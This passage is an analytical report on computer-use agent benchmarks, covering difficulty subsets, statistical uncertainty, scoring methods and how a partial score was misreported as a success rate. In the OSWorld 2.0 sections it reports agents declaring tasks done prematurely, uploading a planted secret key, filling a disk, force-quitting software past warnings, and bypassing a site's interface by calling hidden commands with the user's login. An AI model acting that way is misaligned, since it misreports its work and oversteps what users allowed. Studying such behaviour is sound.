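or zero if this comes out negative. With 74 hard tasks out of 300:

| Overall accuracy | Failures | Lowest possible accuracy on hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 61.3% | 116 | 0% |
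| 80% | 60 | 19% |
| 90% | 30 | 59% |
| 97% | 9 | 88% |

An agent with Operator's overall score could have failed every hard task, and one scoring 90% overall could still have failed two in five of them. At 97%, too few failures remain for a large gap between overall and hard-task accuracy. The gap has to shrink as overall scores approach the maximum, so a small gap at that point is partly a result of arithmetic.

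Small subsets also make the hard figure less certain. The 95% margin of error for Operator's hard tasks is

1.96 × √(0.432 × 0.568 / 74) ≈ 0.113

or about 11 points either way, compared with 5.5 for all 300 tasks. Its true success rate on tasks like these could plausibly be anywhere from 32% to 54%. The 40-point difference between its easy and hard results is still far too large to be chance. For two agents that each complete about half the hard tasks, however, a difference of less than about 16 points could be.

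### Online-Mind2Web from 2025 to 2026

People graded all the results below. The figures for newer agents come from Careerflow's site, *Assessing the Real State of Web Agents*. Careerflow now handles the benchmark's human grading.

| Agent | Easy | Medium | Hard | Overall | Overall minus hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeeAct | 60.2% | 25.2% | 8.1% | 30.7% | 22.6 |
| Claude 3.5 | 56.6% | 20.3% | 14.9% | 29.0% | 14.1 |
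| Claude 3.7 | 90.4% | 49.0% | 32.4% | 56.3% | 23.9 |
| Operator | 83.1% | 58.0% | 43.2% | 61.3% | 18.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | 77.1% | 71.3% | 55.4% | 69.0% | 13.6 |
| Navigator n1 | 90.1% | 76.2% | 71.1% | 78.7% | 7.6 |
| Navigator n1.5 | 100% | 96.5% | 96.1% | 97.3% | 1.2 |
| Hark Handoff | 100% | 95.0% | 100% | 97.7% | −2.3 |

An agent can have a wider gap than another and still do better on hard tasks. Claude 3.7 completed 24 hard tasks and Claude 3.5 completed 11, but Claude 3.7's gap was almost 10 points wider because it had improved even more on easy tasks. SeeAct's gap was about the same as Claude 3.7's, though it completed only 6 hard tasks. The gap is small when an agent fails or completes nearly everything. It tends to be widest in between, when an agent reliably completes easy tasks but still fails many hard ones.

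Gemini 2.5 Computer Use completed 5 fewer of the 83 easy tasks than Operator, but 19 more of the 143 medium tasks and 9 more of the 74 hard ones. Its overall lead of 7.7 points therefore came entirely from the medium and hard tasks, which take a person at least six steps. The differences on easy and hard tasks could each be due to chance, while the lead on medium tasks is more convincing.

The tasks changed slightly over this period because the maintainers replace those that stop working. Gemini's percentages fit the original split of 83, 143 and 74. Both Navigator results fit a split of 81, 143 and 76, and Hark Handoff's medium result fits 134 successes out of 141. Reweighting Operator's results to the Navigator split lowers its overall score by less than 0.3 points, so the change in proportions matters little. But the percentages can't show how many tasks the maintainers replaced or whether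 the replacements were easier.

Navigator n1.5 failed 8 tasks, 5 medium and 3 hard. If the number of steps made no difference, about 2 of the 8 failures would be on hard tasks, so there is little sign that longer tasks still give it particular trouble. Hark Handoff's 7 failures were all on medium tasks. It failed none of the roughly 76 hard tasks, but its true failure rate on them could still be as high as 4%.

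Grading differences are now as large as the share of tasks left unsolved. Yutori first scored its own Navigator n1.5 at 94.5%, and the OSU NLP Group and Careerflow then scored it at 97.3%. The difference is about 8 tasks, as many as n1.5 still fails under the higher score. The ranking of the best agents could therefore depend on how reviewers grade a few borderline runs.

Several other developers report overall scores above 90%, but they often grade their own runs and don't break down the results by difficulty. Careerflow also mentions an agent, Blink, whose developer reports that it completed every task. Developers pay Careerflow $3,500 to grade the 300 runs, and part of the fee goes to the OSU group. Paid testing is common in many industries, and Careerflow says it has no stake in the results, but the developers who pay for the grading have an interest in high scores.

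The best score on hard tasks rose from 43% to over 96% in about a year and a half. Some of that improvement may come from new tools. Navigator n1.5 can run code on web pages, which n1 could not, so a task that takes a person 15 steps may take the agent 5. The accuracy figures don't separate the effect of these tools from that of a better model.

### What makes a task hard?

Grading difficulty by the number of steps a person takes is useful because the grades don't depend on any agent's results. TinyFish's example of an easy task is to view the credit cards on Marriott's website. Its example of a hard one is to choose four upper-section tickets for a Kevin Hart show in New York within the next three months and see the price with fees. The hard task requires the agent to search for the event, set a location and date range, choose a show and a section, and change the number of tickets. A mistake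 at any of these steps can make the result wrong.

The step count partly reflects how much an agent has to use a website. Xue and colleagues' Google-only agent completed nearly half of the easy tasks in its sample, 18% of the medium ones and 3% of the hard ones (one of 33). This kind of shortcut rarely works on tasks that take a person more than ten steps.

But a person's step count doesn't reflect obstacles that only agents face. TinyFish's agent failed 40 of the 300 tasks, 12 of them because the website blocked it as a bot. Eight of the 40 failures were on apartments.com. A person might find an apartment there in four clicks, so the benchmark would rate the task easy even though the agent couldn't complete it. The cutoffs are also somewhat arbitrary, since a 10-step task counts as medium and an 11-step task as hard.

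GAIA, a 2023 benchmark of 466 questions for general assistants, has three levels of difficulty, based on how many steps and tools a person needs to answer. Level 1 questions take at most about five steps and one tool, such as a web browser. Level 2 questions take roughly five to ten steps and a combination of tools. Level 3 questions can take any number of steps and tools. In the first tests, GPT-4 with plug-ins answered 30.3% of the 146 questions at level 1, 9.7% of the 245 at level 2 and none of the 75 at level 3, for an overall accuracy of about 15%.

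People answered 92% of GAIA's questions overall and 87% at level 3. The higher levels mostly took them more work and led to only slightly more mistakes, so GPT-4's score of zero shows a weakness in the agent rather than questions too hard for a capable person. The gap had narrowed a great deal by 2025, when an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard answered about 82%, 73% and 65% of the questions at the three levels. That test used the 165 questions whose answers are public, so an agent with web access might find some of them online. Only 26 of the questions are at level 3, which gives the level 3 figure a margin of error of 18 points either way.

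MedBrowseComp, which has tested both deep research agents and computer-use agents on medical questions, instead counts the linked facts an agent has to find. A question might lead from a clinical trial to the drug it tested, and then to the company that makes the drug. This describes the structure of a question more directly than a step count does, but links can differ greatly in difficulty. Finding a drug's manufacturer may take one search, while finding an obscure trial from a description of its patients may take fifty.

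### When a model's failures decide what is hard

SealQA, a 2025 benchmark, contains questions for which web searches return conflicting or unhelpful results. It selects its hardest questions by testing them on models, and its core set, Seal-0, has 111 questions that several leading models of the time failed on repeated attempts. BrowseComp screened its questions in a similar way. This method ensures that a new benchmark is difficult when it comes out, but it also exaggerates the weakness of the models used for screening.

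Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly. It tries them all once, and a researcher puts the 50 or so that it fails into a "hard" subset. The subset contains only failures, so the model's accuracy on it is 0%. If the model tries those questions again, it gets about half of them right, because they were no harder than the others and it was unlucky the first time.

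In a more realistic case, the model has a 90% chance on 50 of the questions and a 10% chance on the other 50. Its overall accuracy is again 50%. On the first attempt it fails about 5 of the easier questions and 45 of the harder ones. Its expected accuracy when it tries those 50 again is

(5 × 0.9 + 45 × 0.1) / 50 = 18%

The subset is difficult for this model, but less so than the original 0% implies. If the researcher keeps only questions that the model fails three times in a row, hardly any of the easier ones remain. The expected accuracy on a further attempt then falls to about 10%, the model's true rate on the harder half. Requiring repeated failures, as Seal-0 does, therefore removes most of the effect of bad luck.

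The hardest subset can reflect weaknesses peculiar to the model used to screen the questions. Suppose that model does badly on the harder 50 of 100 questions because it can't read scanned documents. A later model that can read them may find these questions no harder than the other 50. If it gets half of the whole benchmark right, it could score 50% on the harder questions, where the earlier model scored close to zero. How much of the difficulty carries over depends on whether the two models fail for the same reasons.

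Seal-0's results fit this account but don't prove it. In the first tests, o3 and o4-mini, two OpenAI reasoning models with search tools, answered 17.1% and 6.3% of the questions correctly. In November 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot reported 56.3% for its model Kimi K2 Thinking. Later models are also generally better at searching, so the way SealQA selected its questions explains at most part of the rise.

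Building a hard subset from the tasks an agent fails also picks up broken tasks. Suppose 5 tasks out of 100 are impossible to complete because of a fault, and an agent completes 76 of the other 95. The 5 broken tasks are 5% of the benchmark but 21% of the agent's 24 failures. If those failures become the hard subset, no agent can complete more than 19 of its 24 tasks, or 79%. A researcher would have to inspect the subset by hand to tell which failures reflect the agent's limits and which come from faulty tasks.

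Defining hard tasks by a step count fixed in advance avoids these problems, but the count can go out of date when agents gain new tools. Selecting the tasks that models fail keeps up with current abilities, but it ties the measure to a particular generation of models. When a report gives accuracy on "hard" tasks, readers need to know how the tasks were selected and, if models were used to screen them, which models.

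### The gap on professional work

Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) built the benchmark in *Agents' Last Exam* to stay difficult for longer. They asked specialists for projects they had already completed, often over days or weeks, and turned these into 1,490 tasks across 55 fields. A task might involve editing a running animal into another video or recreating a small computer game in a particular program. The agent works on a virtual machine with a graphical screen and a command line. A program usually grades the agent's files by comparing them with a hidden reference.

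The researchers released about a tenth of the tasks publicly, in three groups:

- The Near-Term group has 67 tasks that the leading agents of the time could partly complete.
- The Full-Spectrum group has 55 tasks, chosen to cover all 55 fields.
- The Last-Exam group has 38 tasks, which the paper describes as the hardest and on which most agents passed none.

Although the Full-Spectrum group is in the middle, it measures breadth as much as difficulty. The groups add up to 160 tasks but the public set has 152, so some tasks belong to more than one group and the weighted average here is only approximate.

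An agent passes a task only if it earns full credit. The table below shows the share of tasks each of four agents passed, and its average score on the hardest group when partial credit is included.

| Harness and model | Near-Term | Full-Spectrum | Last-Exam | Overall | Last-Exam, partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 38.1% | 22.7% | 0% | 24.0% | 11.2% |
| ALE-Claw, GPT-5.5 | 32.8% | 23.6% | 2.6% | 23.0% | 12.8% |
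| Claude Code, Claude Fable 5 | 34.3% | 20.9% | 0% | 22.0% | 5.2% |
| Cursor, Claude Opus 4.7 | 29.9% | 20.0% | 2.6% | 20.4% | 11.4% |

The highest result on the hardest group, 2.6%, is one task passed out of 38. With so few tasks, an agent with a true pass rate of 5% has about a one in seven chance of passing none. Claude Fable 5 passed none, which is compatible with a true pass rate of up to about 8% and doesn't show that it was worse at these tasks than the agents that passed one. The gap between its accuracy on the hardest tasks and its overall accuracy is still real, because if it could pass the hardest tasks at its overall rate of 22%, it would have less than a one in 10,000 chance of passing none.

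The strict rule for a pass isn't the main reason for the zeros, because Claude Fable 5 averaged only 5.2% on the hardest group even with partial credit. On the Near-Term tasks, its average with partial credit was 63.4%, nearly twice its pass rate, so it often came close to passing. The 5.2% may still understate its progress, because many tasks have a condition that the agent must meet before anything else counts. For instance, if a cutting path for a machine tool would cause a collision, the task scores zero however good the rest of the path is.

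Time limits don't seem to explain the zeros either, since only 3.8% of all runs reached the five-hour limit. When Sun and colleagues classified the failures of Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7, about three-quarters involved a misunderstanding of the task or a poor choice of approach. They attribute these failures mainly to a lack of specialist knowledge. Agents also tended to write their own scripts when the task called for professional software with a graphical interface. The ticket search on Online-Mind2Web is hard in a quite different way, since a person with no special training could complete every step.

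The description of the hardest group raises the same concern as Seal-0. If the researchers put tasks in this group partly because agents had failed them, the low scores are partly a result of that selection. Bad luck is unlikely to explain much of the low scores, since results were near zero even with partial credit. But for a model with different strengths, the gap between this group and the other tasks could be smaller than the first results suggest.

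The same kind of selection, on a larger scale, helps explain why gaps keep reopening. When agents do well on existing benchmarks, researchers build new ones and look for tasks that current agents can't do. Codex with GPT-5.5 scored 82% on the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench, but 23.3% on the 105 tasks in Agents' Last Exam that agents can attempt on Linux without a graphical desktop. Similarly, agents do well on the short tasks of the original OSWorld, but *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) reports that their completion rate falls towards zero on its longest workflows. Scores are lower on the newer tests because these contain more of the work that the older ones left out, not because agents have become worse.

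### Better overall scores, but no word on the hardest tasks

Overall scores on Agents' Last Exam rose quickly during 2026. In July, Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol passed 30.6% of the 152 public tasks. An archived leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam*, later listed Claude Opus 5.5 at 38.2% and GPT-6 Astra at 34.2%. Gemini 4 Carbon has the best result on the current version of the benchmark, at 45.9% (Snorkel AI, *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*).

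The last of these figures isn't comparable with the others, because version 1.1 has only 122 tasks, while the first version had 152. GPT-6 Astra passed 52 tasks on each version, but its score rose from 34.2% to 42.6%. Claude Opus 5.5 went from 58 passes to 53, yet its score rose from 38.2% to 43.4%. The scores probably rose because the new version has proportionally fewer tasks that the models fail, rather than because the models improved.

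Neither leaderboard divides its results by difficulty, and the overall scores don't show how agents did on the hardest tasks. The first version has 152 tasks, 38 of them in the hardest group. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 58 tasks, all of which could be among the other 114. An agent could even score 75% overall without passing any of the hardest 38. The increase from 22% to 38% is substantial progress on professional work, but it doesn't show whether the best agents can now do any more of the hardest projects than they could in June.

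It isn't clear how many of the hardest tasks remain in version 1.1. If the maintainers removed many of them, a high score would be easier to reach. If they replaced them with equally hard tasks, a score of 45.9% might include some successes at that level. Publishing the pass rate and number of tasks for each difficulty group would resolve this.

### Which figure should a user rely on?

Accuracy on hard tasks arguably deserves more attention than the overall score. People can often do the easy tasks themselves in a minute or two, so an agent saves them little time. An agent would be most useful for harder tasks such as choosing concert tickets under several conditions or preparing a specialist's files. An agent can therefore score well on a benchmark with many easy tasks while failing at the work its users most want to hand over.

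One objection to relying on hard subsets is that they are too small and arbitrary to be very informative, and that agents soon solve them anyway. Online-Mind2Web partly supports this. Its 74 hard tasks couldn't reliably distinguish Operator from Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Operator completed 43% of them, but within a year and a half the leading agents were completing nearly all of them, so its score was not evidence of a lasting limit on web agents.

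Both positions depend on one set of weights being right for everybody, though the benchmark's proportions are just its designers' choice. Users can instead calculate a weighted average for their own mix of tasks. The table below shows this calculation with the 2025 results for two invented users. One has 80% easy tasks, 15% medium and 5% hard, and the other has 10% easy, 30% medium and 60% hard.

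| Agent | Benchmark's mix | Mostly easy tasks | Mostly hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | 56.3% | 81.3% | 43.2% |
| Operator | 61.3% | 77.3% | 51.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | 69.0% | 75.1% | 62.3% |

Claude 3.7 comes last on the benchmark's own mix of tasks but first for the user with mostly easy tasks. For that user, the differences are small enough to be chance, so there is no strong reason to prefer any of the three. For the user with mostly hard tasks, Gemini leads Claude 3.7 by 19 points, a gap too large to dismiss.

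Scores also vary by field. In the tests by Sun and colleagues, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 averaged roughly 55% to 85% in computational mathematics and in agriculture and environment, but below 25% in education. Some fields have only a few tasks, so these figures are rough. For a teacher, the education scores may still be more relevant than the overall score or the score on the hardest group.

Results by difficulty are most informative when overall accuracy is in the middle of its range. Near zero, the agent fails almost everything, and near 100% there are too few failures to analyse. Accuracy on Agents' Last Exam is now in the middle range, so a breakdown of its newest scores by difficulty would be far more informative than another overall percentage. Accuracy on Online-Mind2Web is now above that range, and results on its three difficulty levels no longer distinguish the best agents from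 one another.

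## Why do agents finish so few long tasks when they get most of the steps right?

The best agents complete close to 90% of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified, but a typical one takes a person only about two minutes. The 108 tasks in OSWorld 2.0, a newer benchmark from XLANG Lab, take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. Claude Opus 4.8, the best model in the first tests in June 2026, met every requirement in 20.6% of these tasks, a measure called strict completion. Its partial score, the average share of a task's checkpoints that it met whether or not it finished the task, was 54.8%.

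### What the tasks involve

Each task is a complete piece of work, such as filling out a visa application, recreating a machine part from an engineering drawing or editing a video to match an example. Nearly 70% of the tasks take a person more than an hour, and about 65% need at least two programs or online services. A small group of trained annotators wrote most of the tasks. The team also used a language model to propose tasks, but many of the proposals had unrealistic files or combined unrelated operations.

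The agents work with private copies of 31 web services. MailHub stands in for Gmail, for example, and TeamChat for Slack. The copies have different names partly so that an agent that closes a tab doesn't end up on the real Gmail. Evaluators can set each service's starting contents and read its final state, as they can in WebArena. Agents can still search the open web.

In 10 of the tasks, emails or chat messages arrive while the agent is working and change what it has to do. A language model simulates the user and answers the agent's questions using only a fixed set of facts about the task. Six tasks test whether the agent notices that something is missing or wrong and asks about it.

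After each run, programs compare the final state with an average of about 27 checkpoints, whatever order the agent worked in. An LLM judge decides some checkpoints, worth 11.5% of the total marks. Two annotators completed every task before its release. This shows that the tasks are possible, but not how often a professional would meet every checkpoint on a first attempt.

### An expense claim in 493 steps

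In one task, the user has been to NeurIPS, a large AI conference, and given a talk at Stanford, and wants to reclaim the costs. The receipts are in the user's inbox, the charges are in a bank account, and the employer's reimbursement guide is open on the screen. *OSWorld 2.0* follows one agent through the task:

1. By step 9, the agent has reached the part of the guide that gives an account code for each kind of cost, such as 10120 for conference airfare.
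2. It opens the emails with receipts for the flights and two Airbnb stays. One receipt lists $1,846.00 for four nights, a service fee of $260.61 and taxes of $247.38. The agent has to pick out the total, $2,353.99.
3. At step 139, it opens an old expense report to find the user's employee number and cost centre, which appear nowhere else.
4. At step 249, it filters the bank account by travel, finds four charges and checks them against the receipts.
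5. At step 274, it runs a short program that puts images of the evidence into three documents.
6. At step 290, it starts the claim form. It enters five expenses, attaches the documents, chooses an approver and submits the claim at step 492.

The agent needed the account codes almost 300 steps after reading them. Partway through the task, an email arrives that changes the claim. The task also includes an inconsistency that the agent should raise with the user.

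The claim earned a partial score of 0.76 because the agent got the location for a daily allowance wrong and left some images out of the attachments. The task therefore counts as unfinished, just as it would if the agent had never opened the form. This scoring is harsh, but an employer could reject the claim for either mistake, and the user would then have to find and fix it.

### What the first agents finished, and at what cost

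The agents had up to 500 steps per task. The first three models in the table could take several actions per step, and the others took one. The last column is the cost per task divided by the completion rate.

| Model | Tasks finished | Partial score | Cost per task | Cost per finished task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | $72 | $351 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | $34 | $185 |
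| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | $26 | $196 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% | 41.5% | $22 | $269 |
| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | 22.3% | $2 | $52 |
| Kimi 2.6 | 4.6% | 22.1% | $7 | $143 |
| Qwen 3.7-Plus | 2.8% | 21.5% | $4 | $136 |

MiniMax M3 had the lowest cost per finished task, even though it failed more than 95% of the tasks it attempted. The total cost to a user would be much higher, because someone would have to check the work on about 22 tasks to find each one it had finished.

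GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 had nearly the same partial score, but Opus 4.7 finished more tasks. *OSWorld 2.0* concludes that the Claude Opus models are better at turning progress into finished work. The evidence for this is thin, because when Opus 4.7 could take only one action per step, its partial score barely changed but it finished only 13.9% of the tasks, one percentage point more than GPT-5.5.

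Allowing more steps raised partial scores more than completion rates. Snorkel AI, which helped build the benchmark, reports results at three step limits in the leaderboard on its *Computer Use* page. With one action per step, Opus 4.7 finished 4.6% of tasks within 150 steps, 13.0% within 300 and 13.9% within 500. Between 300 and 500 steps, its partial score rose from 39.8% to 49.1%, but it finished only one more task. GPT-5.5 finished 13.0% at all three limits.

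The extra steps didn't help GPT-5.5 because it rarely used them. The researchers had GPT-5.5 label the behaviour in four models' runs, including its own, and people checked the labels. The step or time limit seriously affected only one of GPT-5.5's 108 runs. In 90 runs, it stopped or declared the task done while important work remained or without checking the result properly.

### Longer tasks

Two annotators estimated how long each task would take a skilled person. The table shows how many tasks four of the models finished in each time range.

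| Time for a person | Number of tasks | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45 minutes | 25 | 20.0% | 24.0% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
| 45 to 90 minutes | 21 | 19.0% | 19.0% | 14.3% | 9.5% |
| 90 to 137 minutes | 24 | 16.7% | 16.7% | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| 137 to 163 minutes | 21 | 5.0% | 4.8% | 9.5% | 0% |
| Over 163 minutes | 17 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

None of the four agents finished any of the 17 longest tasks. This alone is weak evidence of a limit, since an agent with a 13% chance of finishing each task, whatever its length, would fail all 17 about 9% of the time. The two longest groups together give stronger evidence, because GPT-5.5 finished only one of those 38 tasks but 14 of the 70 tasks under 137 minutes. The boundaries between groups are approximate, because the annotators gave ranges such as "2–5 hours" and the researchers used the midpoints.

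Task length made surprisingly little difference below about two hours. GPT-5.5 finished 16.7% of tasks between 90 and 137 minutes long. It would have finished only 0.3% of two-hour tasks (0.24⁴) if each were a chain of four independent half-hour pieces and it had a 24% chance of completing each piece. Some long tasks evidently suit an agent well from start to finish.

Agents also struggle with some short tasks. For 44% of the tasks that take a person less than half an hour, the average partial score across five models was below 30%. In one of these, the agent has to book a hotel room while a pop-up offer moves around the screen. A person would close the pop-up almost without thinking, but by the time the agent has taken a screenshot, found the close button and clicked, the button has moved.

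### Missed messages, guesses and unchecked work

*OSWorld 2.0* attributes most failures to losing track of the task rather than to difficulty with clicking or writing code. In one task, the agent must fill in a purchase order form according to rules a manager posted in a chat channel. While the agent works, the manager grants an exception for a camera, then raises the limit on hardware from $1,000 to $2,000 and changes the approved supplier. An agent that read the rules only at the start would follow the old rules correctly and still get the form wrong.

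GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 both failed this task. GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying file directly and overwrote a row it was supposed to leave alone. Opus 4.7 kept the spreadsheet intact but missed an approval that arrived late.

The visa task tests whether an agent asks instead of guessing. The student's bank certificate shows $12,000, but the programme costs $18,000. Weaker agents submitted the application anyway. Opus 4.7 noticed the shortfall, asked the user for a new certificate, checked it and then submitted. It still lost marks because the scoring program compared answers incorrectly.

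The researchers also sorted the agents' activity into categories and found that every model spent less than 7% of it on recovering from errors, compared with about 15% on working out what was on the screen. They expect that more self-checking would produce large gains. That may be right, but they have no comparable figure for people, and an agent that made few mistakes would also spend little time fixing them. The labels for early stopping are better evidence that agents check too little.

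Their main conclusion, that agents are weakest when information is hidden or changing, is based on reading individual runs. Scores on those tasks were not unusually low. On the 43 tasks that depend on unstated information, Opus 4.7 had a partial score of 50.4% and GPT-5.5 had 47.3%, both close to their averages. They did worse on tasks that involve following a tutorial, at 43.2% and 37.5%. Each model also finished 3 of the 10 tasks with changing requirements, which is above its overall completion rate. The researchers warn that these totals can mislead, because an agent may fail before it reaches the hidden information or find a way around it. The results on changing requirements are also uncertain because there were only 10 such tasks.

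Clicking is also a bigger problem than the paper's summary suggests. According to the labels, Opus 4.7 had trouble reading or using the screen in 46% of its runs, and GPT-5.5 did in 20%. Even so, *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* found a similar overall pattern when it audited five other benchmarks, with more of the genuine failures involving faults in planning and checking than in clicking and locating things.

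Faults in the test may cause some of the failures. About 43% of GPT-5.5's runs and 40% of Opus 4.7's are labeled as having a possible mismatch between the agent's work and what the environment or scoring program recorded. This category is broad and includes expired logins and missing files, so the figures don't mean that 40% of the scores are wrong. But, as with the office tasks in KNOWS, even a few faulty checks can sharply lower strict completion while barely changing the partial score.

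### Side effects that the score leaves out

An agent can finish a task and still do harm. In one task, the agent has to complete a machine-learning project and upload the code to GitLab, a code-sharing site. Claude Sonnet 4.6 earned full marks, but it uploaded a file containing a fake secret access key that the researchers had planted. It had seen the key while reading the file but had only considered whether the program would run.

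In another task, an agent saw that the computer had about 398 MB of free space and downloaded 372 MB of audio files anyway, and the disk filled up. In a third, an agent met an unexpected prompt in LibreOffice, an office program, so it repeatedly force-quit the program and ignored warnings about recovering documents.

*OSWorld 2.0* includes eight checks for severe side effects on some of its tasks and reports the results separately from the main score. It also examines all 216 runs by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. In about 14% of them, the agent read hidden data from a browser or program. In about 33%, it bypassed the visible interface, which Opus 4.7 did in 45 tasks and GPT-5.5 in 27.

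Most of Opus 4.7's cases involved changes to the computer's set-up, and some of those may have been harmless, so the 33% is not a rate of harm. Other cases are more worrying, such as when GPT-5.5 got past the moving pop-up in the hotel task by reading the website's code, finding its hidden commands and calling them with the user's login. It stopped before entering personal details, as the user had asked, and earned full marks. On a real booking site, though, the same method could skip a page that shows a fee or a cancellation rule.

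### Scores since June

By early December 2026, several newer models had beaten the June results. The table combines Snorkel AI's leaderboard with figures collected by Steel.dev, which tracks results on agent benchmarks.

| Agent | Who reported it | Tasks finished | Partial score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, first entry | Snorkel AI | 44.3% | 77.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 41.7% | 77.9% |
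| Muse Spark 1.3 | Snorkel AI | 39.3% | 69.6% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta, its developer | 32.0% | 66.9% |
| Claude Opus 5, second entry | Snorkel AI | 31.4% | 68.3% |
| Sai | Simular, its developer | 28.3% | 73.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Snorkel AI | 27.3% | 62.7% |

Anthropic modified some of the tasks and the grading for its test of Claude Fable 5.1, so that result isn't directly comparable with the others. A new release of the benchmark in August also changed tasks and grading.

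The two entries for Claude Opus 5 are 13 points apart, and Snorkel AI gives no reason. The model appears twice at each of five effort levels, and at four of these levels one entry is higher on both measures, which suggests a difference in the set-up or the release rather than luck. Two other tests of Opus 5 gave partial scores close to the lower entry. Anthropic averaged 70.6% over five runs, and OpenAI got 70.2% in a run on a subset of the tasks.

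The first entry's 44.33% also can't be a whole number of tasks out of 108. It equals 43 out of 97, so 11 tasks may have gone unscored. Muse Spark's 39.25% equals 42 out of 107, so one of its tasks may have gone unscored too. If all the unscored tasks counted as failures, the scores would be 39.8% and 38.9%, a difference of one task.

Neither Snorkel AI nor Steel.dev lists an OSWorld 2.0 result for the newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, although Snorkel AI lists them at 46.9% and 47.5% on the current version of Agents' Last Exam. For the earlier GPT-6 Astra, Steel.dev lists only a partial score of 72.6%, which covers the tasks that don't need the open web.

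Developers can also change the test less visibly, by choosing which models act as the judge and the simulated user. *OSWorld 2.0* used Claude Sonnet 4.6 for both roles in its own tests. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), which tested a system that combines screen control with typed commands, used the same Qwen model for the agent, the judge and the simulated user. A judge may score work from its own model more leniently, as WebVoyager's judges seemed to do.

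### How 28% became "three-quarters"

Sai earned a partial score of 73% on OSWorld 2.0 but finished only 28.25% of the tasks, so a person would have had to correct or complete nearly three-quarters of them. When Simular announced the result in August, *AI Agents Reach 73% on OSWorld 2.0 Benchmark* (Cross, 2026), an article on the site Auton AI News, called the 73% a "success rate" and said roughly three-quarters of tasks "could be handled without human intervention".

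Many published figures for this benchmark are partial scores, which a reader could easily mistake for the share of tasks each model finished. Steel.dev and Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* both rank agents by partial score, while Epoch AI charts strict completion. TechRadar reported that GPT-6 Astra "scored 72.6%", compared with 65.7% for GPT-5.6 and 70.2% for Claude Opus 5, and these are also partial scores.

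An agent's partial score is a poor guide to how many tasks it finished. An agent with a partial score of 73% could have finished 73% of the tasks and scored zero on the rest, or missed about a quarter of the checkpoints in every task and finished none. Two agents can also rank in the opposite order on the two measures. Sai is ahead of Muse Spark 1.3 on partial score but behind it on tasks finished, in both of Muse Spark's tests.

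### Why failures cluster

With 27 checkpoints in a task, even a high success rate on each one could leave almost nothing finished. If Claude Fable 5.1 had an independent 77.9% chance of meeting each checkpoint, its chance of meeting all of them would be

0.779²⁷ ≈ 0.0012

or about 0.1%. It would probably not finish a single one of the 108 tasks, but it finished 41.7%, or 45 tasks. To reach that figure with independent checkpoints, it would need a success rate of about 97% on each.

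Its failures must therefore cluster in certain tasks. This happens partly because some tasks are harder than others, which also explains why repeated attempts at a benchmark tend to succeed or fail on the same tasks. It also happens because one mistake can make an agent fail several checkpoints. In the purchase order task, an agent that misses the new hardware limit may wrongly reject every item that costs between $1,000 and $2,000.

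The two published figures also show how close agents came on the tasks they didn't finish. A finished task has a partial score of 100%, so if *s* is the share of tasks finished and *p* is the partial score, the average on the unfinished tasks is

(*p* − *s*) / (1 − *s*)

| Agent | Average partial score on unfinished tasks | Checkpoints missed, out of 27 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 42% | 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% | 15 |
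| Muse Spark 1.3 (Snorkel AI) | 50% | 14 |
| Claude Opus 5, second entry | 54% | 12 |
| Claude Opus 5, first entry | 60% | 11 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 62% | 10 |
| Sai | 62% | 10 |

The last column is approximate because some checkpoints carry more weight than others. The averages suggest that agents usually fell well short of finishing, although *OSWorld 2.0* describes strict completion as a hard "last mile". On tasks they didn't finish, the June agents typically missed more than half the marks, and even Fable 5.1 missed more than a third. The expense claim, which scored 0.76, was much closer to finished than most.

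So agents get most of the steps right mainly because they complete some tasks without any errors. This is better for users than a few errors in every task, provided they can tell which tasks are finished. They can't rely on the agents to tell them, because agents often stop too early.

### Scoring the steps of short tasks

OSWorld 2.0 checks only the final state, so it can't show directly where a run went wrong. *OSWorld-Pro* (Yi Dong, 2026) introduced a benchmark in September that scores the steps along the way. Its more than 300 tasks contain over 2,800 subgoals, about nine per task, and many subgoals depend on earlier ones. LLM judges decide whether the agent met each subgoal, and the scoring is based on more than 67,000 human annotations.

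Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7% on OSWorld-Pro, compared with 83.4% on the original OSWorld. The pattern is reversed on OSWorld 2.0, where partial credit raises the score. An agent may have reached the right final state after skipping a subgoal or by a route the annotators didn't expect. In the second case, the lower score would penalise a legitimate method, much as Mind2Web did when it compared each click with a recording. Judges stricter than OSWorld's state checks could also lower the score. The 7.7-point difference therefore doesn't show that OSWorld's final-state checks passed bad work.

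The benchmark is more useful for diagnosis. It showed that some models still make clicking errors and take actions that don't advance any subgoal. Two agents with the same success rate may need different fixes if one has trouble with the keyboard and the other keeps clicking just outside the button.

### Are larger models a dead end?

In July 2026, Steelman Labs' *Computer use is far from solved* argued that the industry's usual answer to poor results, "larger models and more tokens", is a dead end for computer use. It cited the 20.6% result and argued that agents spend enormous amounts of reasoning avoiding the interface, using methods that won't carry over to real software. *OSWorld 2.0* says, more mildly, that progress depends less on larger models or budgets than on agents that can follow a changing screen, keep track of a long task and catch their own mistakes.

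The June results gave both arguments some support. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote about 224,000 tokens per task, six times as many as GPT-5.5, but finished only 7.6 percentage points more of the tasks. At that rate, finishing most of the benchmark would have been extremely expensive.

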